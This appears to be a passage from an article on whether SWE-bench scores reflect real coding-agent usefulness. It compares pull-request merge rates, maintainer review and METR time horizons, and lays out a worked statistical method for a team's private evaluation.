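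At Microsoft, a maintainer started each of the agent's pull requests and chose its task. Staff had 87.1% of their own pull requests merged, although they tended to keep the harder work for themselves. The agent's merge rate was highest for removing old code (84.7%) and lowest for improving performance (54.5%), with bug fixes at 69.4%. Many of the agent's merged pull requests were joint work, since people added their own commits to 52% of them, about five times the rate for human-written pull requests.

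Preparation also made a large difference. Only 38.1% of the agent's pull requests succeeded at first, when it had no build instructions and couldn't download the libraries it needed. The rate rose to 69% after Microsoft began fixing these problems. Better models and more careful choice of tasks probably contributed too, since the later period lasted many months.

A rejected pull request isn't always a failure by the agent. Peralta and colleagues inspected 353 rejections and found clear faults in 35.7%. Another 31.2% had causes such as duplicate work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Agent failures could therefore account for between about 36% and 69% of the rejections.

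A merge doesn't prove that a change works, either. Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that 18 delivered the promised improvement, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. Amplifying found a recorded GitHub review for only 4.2% of the merged Copilot pull requests. Many of those merges may therefore have involved little checking.

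Unrequested contributions from strangers do much worse. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied pull requests that maintainers had called "slop", or low-value generated work. Projects rarely merged them and usually closed them within three days. Because the sample included only pull requests with that label, the study doesn't show how often projects merge AI contributions in general. De Icaza (2026), in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, describes a better experience with SwiftTerm, a terminal library. About 80% of its pull requests now involve AI, and within a year the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right.

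### What the tasks represent

A high score on Verified applies to a narrow kind of work. In their analysis for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain found that five of its 12 projects supply over 80% of the tasks, and that half the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They cite an analysis by Amazon that classed 87% of the tasks as bug fixes, 9% as feature requests and 4% as restructuring. Most are also small:

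| Estimated time for an engineer who knows the code | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | not stated |

The time estimates may be too low. METR had engineers fix four tasks from the shortest group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the table, and Brand and Denain note that nobody reported how well the engineers knew the projects.

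SWE-bench's filters and the screening for Verified favour small, isolated bugs with clear reports. At work, programmers often have to ask what a user meant or persuade colleagues that one design is better than another. No task tests either skill, or whether a model can build on its own earlier changes months later.

One issue in `dotnet/runtime` was a proposal that .NET should reject certain patterns in regular expressions. The agent made the change neatly, but it had to alter existing tests. The reviewer saw from those tests that the old behaviour was deliberate, and closed both the pull request and the issue. SWE-bench has no tasks where the right decision is to leave the code alone.

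In the other case, the agent correctly fixed a reported fault in how .NET decodes text. The engineer who had reported it then found related faults that the agent hadn't looked for, and had to reopen the issue. A benchmark that tested only the reported fault would have marked the task as solved.

### What a high score still shows

METR's results don't make benchmarks useless for comparing models, and METR says so itself. It calculated a time horizon for each model, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time:

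| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Sonnet 4.5 ranks first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks last or joint last on both horizons, but GPT-5 ranks second by the tests and joint last by the maintainers' decisions. The exact minutes are unreliable because SWE-bench has too narrow a range of task lengths, but the pattern suggests that tests can identify large differences between models and may misrank models with similar scores.

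Grading errors also can't explain the rise in scores on SWE-bench tasks from about 2% in 2023 to 97% in 2026. Brand and Denain wrote in 2025 that scores near the maximum on SWE-bench Verified would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium issues in Python repositories on their own. Their conclusion still seems reasonable for familiar projects, although Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

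Some rejected patches may need little more work. At Microsoft, 30% of merged pull requests needed no further commits after the first human comment, and another 33% needed one to three, but these figures exclude pull requests that were never merged. METR's data provide a more direct check because the maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being ready to merge. When METR counted every patch rated more than 80% of the way there, the unadjusted gap fell from 35 points to 24, so about a third of the gap came from patches that were nearly ready. Part of the rest reflects disagreement between reviewers, since the maintainers rated about 15% of the human patches below the same threshold.

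Benchmark scores don't measure whether an agent saves developers time. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, at a time when the best models could solve 40% to 52% of Verified. METR (2026) thinks the tools' effect on developers' speed has probably improved since then, but it considers its newer data unreliable, mainly because more developers refuse to join a study that requires them to do some tasks without AI.

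### A private evaluation

A team can get better evidence from its own code. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Cursor built its own evaluation after noticing that public scores no longer matched developers' opinions of the models. The following procedure suits a smaller team.

The team lists the changes it has merged to private code since the model's training cutoff and draws tasks from the list at random. Changes merged without tests should stay on the list, because excluding them would repeat SWE-bench's bias towards small, isolated bugs. The agent receives each request as its author wrote it. If the original programmer had to ask a question before starting, the team can include the answer.

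An engineer then writes tests for the behaviour that the request states or implies. The old code must fail these tests, while the original change and at least one other valid solution must pass them. Ideally, a second engineer writes the other solution from the request alone. Lu and colleagues also had each task's author try to pass the tests with a deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy programmer might, which can expose weak tests.

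Writing a second solution for every task takes a lot of work. If time is short, the team can start with the tasks that every attempt fails, because those are the most likely to have unfair tests. Tests that are too weak will remain in the other tasks, but the later review should catch some of the wrong patches that pass them.

The agent should have the same tools, instructions and build access as in daily use. Otherwise the results may mainly reflect a missing library, as they did in Microsoft's first month. Running each task several times shows how much the results vary.

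Finally, reviewers read a random sample of the passing patches, mixed with human-written ones. The fairest comparison is with human first drafts that pass the same tests, since merged versions have already been improved in review. The reviewers shouldn't have worked on the original changes or know who wrote each patch. For each patch, they record their decision, how long they spent reviewing it, and how long they think it would take to finish.

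### A worked example with 60 tasks

Suppose a team prepares 60 tasks and runs an agent three times on each, with these results:

| Successful attempts | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 33 |
| 2 of 3 | 9 |
| 1 of 3 | 9 |
| 0 of 3 | 9 |

The agent passes 126 of 180 attempts, or 70%. The margin of error is about 10 points either way and depends on how much success rates vary across the 60 tasks. A single run with the same score would have a margin of 12 points.

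In the first run, 42 patches passed. Reviewers read 30 of these and would merge 18, or 60%, with a margin of 18 points. The share of all attempts that would produce a mergeable patch is then

0.70 × 0.60 = 42%

Both figures contribute to the margin of error on this result:

√((0.60 × 10)² + (0.70 × 18)²) ≈ 14 points

The true share is therefore probably between 28% and 56%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the review, so reading all 42 patches would help more than running the agent again.

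Suppose the reviewers also accept 16 of 20 human first drafts, or 80%. Dividing the agent's acceptance rate by the human rate gives an adjusted rate of 0.60 / 0.80 = 75% for its passing patches. This adjustment is rough because it rests on only 20 human drafts, so the team should report the unadjusted 60% beside it. If seven of the 12 rejected patches need less than half an hour of work, then 25 of the 30 passing patches are useful, or about 58% of all attempts.

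The team can use these figures to estimate the time saved. In daily use there are no hidden tests, so someone has to review every patch. Suppose that this takes 20 minutes, that writing a change by hand takes 90, and that the team starts again whenever it rejects a patch. The average time per task is

20 + (1 − 0.42) × 90 ≈ 72 minutes

Using the agent saves time if more than 20/90, or 22%, of its patches are mergeable. Even the low estimate of 28% is above this threshold. If review took 40 minutes instead of 20, the threshold would rise to 44%, and 60 tasks would be too few to show whether the agent saves time. The calculation leaves out the agent's fees and any faults that appear after merging, which would reduce the saving. It also leaves out the time needed to review human patches and the rejected patches that someone could quickly finish, which would increase the saving.

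Sixty tasks are also too few to separate two good agents. Suppose each makes one attempt at each task, and the first solves 12 tasks that the second fails, while the second solves six that the first fails. The first leads by 10 points, but the margin of error for this paired comparison is about 14, so cost, speed and review time may be better reasons for choosing between them. Reducing the margin of error on a single score of 70% to 5 points would take about 320 tasks.

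### Evidence for different decisions

AI companies also use these scores to decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI says its coding evaluations inform deployment and safety decisions, including those under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks from its models. For this purpose, a score that is too low can be more dangerous than one that is too high, because an unfair test or a poor scaffold can hide an ability that someone will find after release. A safety tester therefore needs to know what the model can do with good tools and many attempts, whereas a team choosing a tool needs to know what the model usually does in one attempt.

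| Decision | Evidence needed | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | Results for each candidate on the same private tasks, with blind review, cost and review time | A lead of a few points on a public leaderboard |
| Tracking progress | Old and new models on the same tasks with the same scaffold and limits, plus a reviewed sample for each model | Scores from different launch announcements |
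| Assessing risk before release | Results with the best available scaffold, high effort and many attempts, on tasks that resemble the feared use, with failures checked for faulty tests | A low score from one attempt with basic tools |
| Planning a migration | A trial on a typical part of the system, with hidden behavioural tests, proof that the old technology is gone, and the hours of human repair | Success rates on projects of under 1,000 lines |
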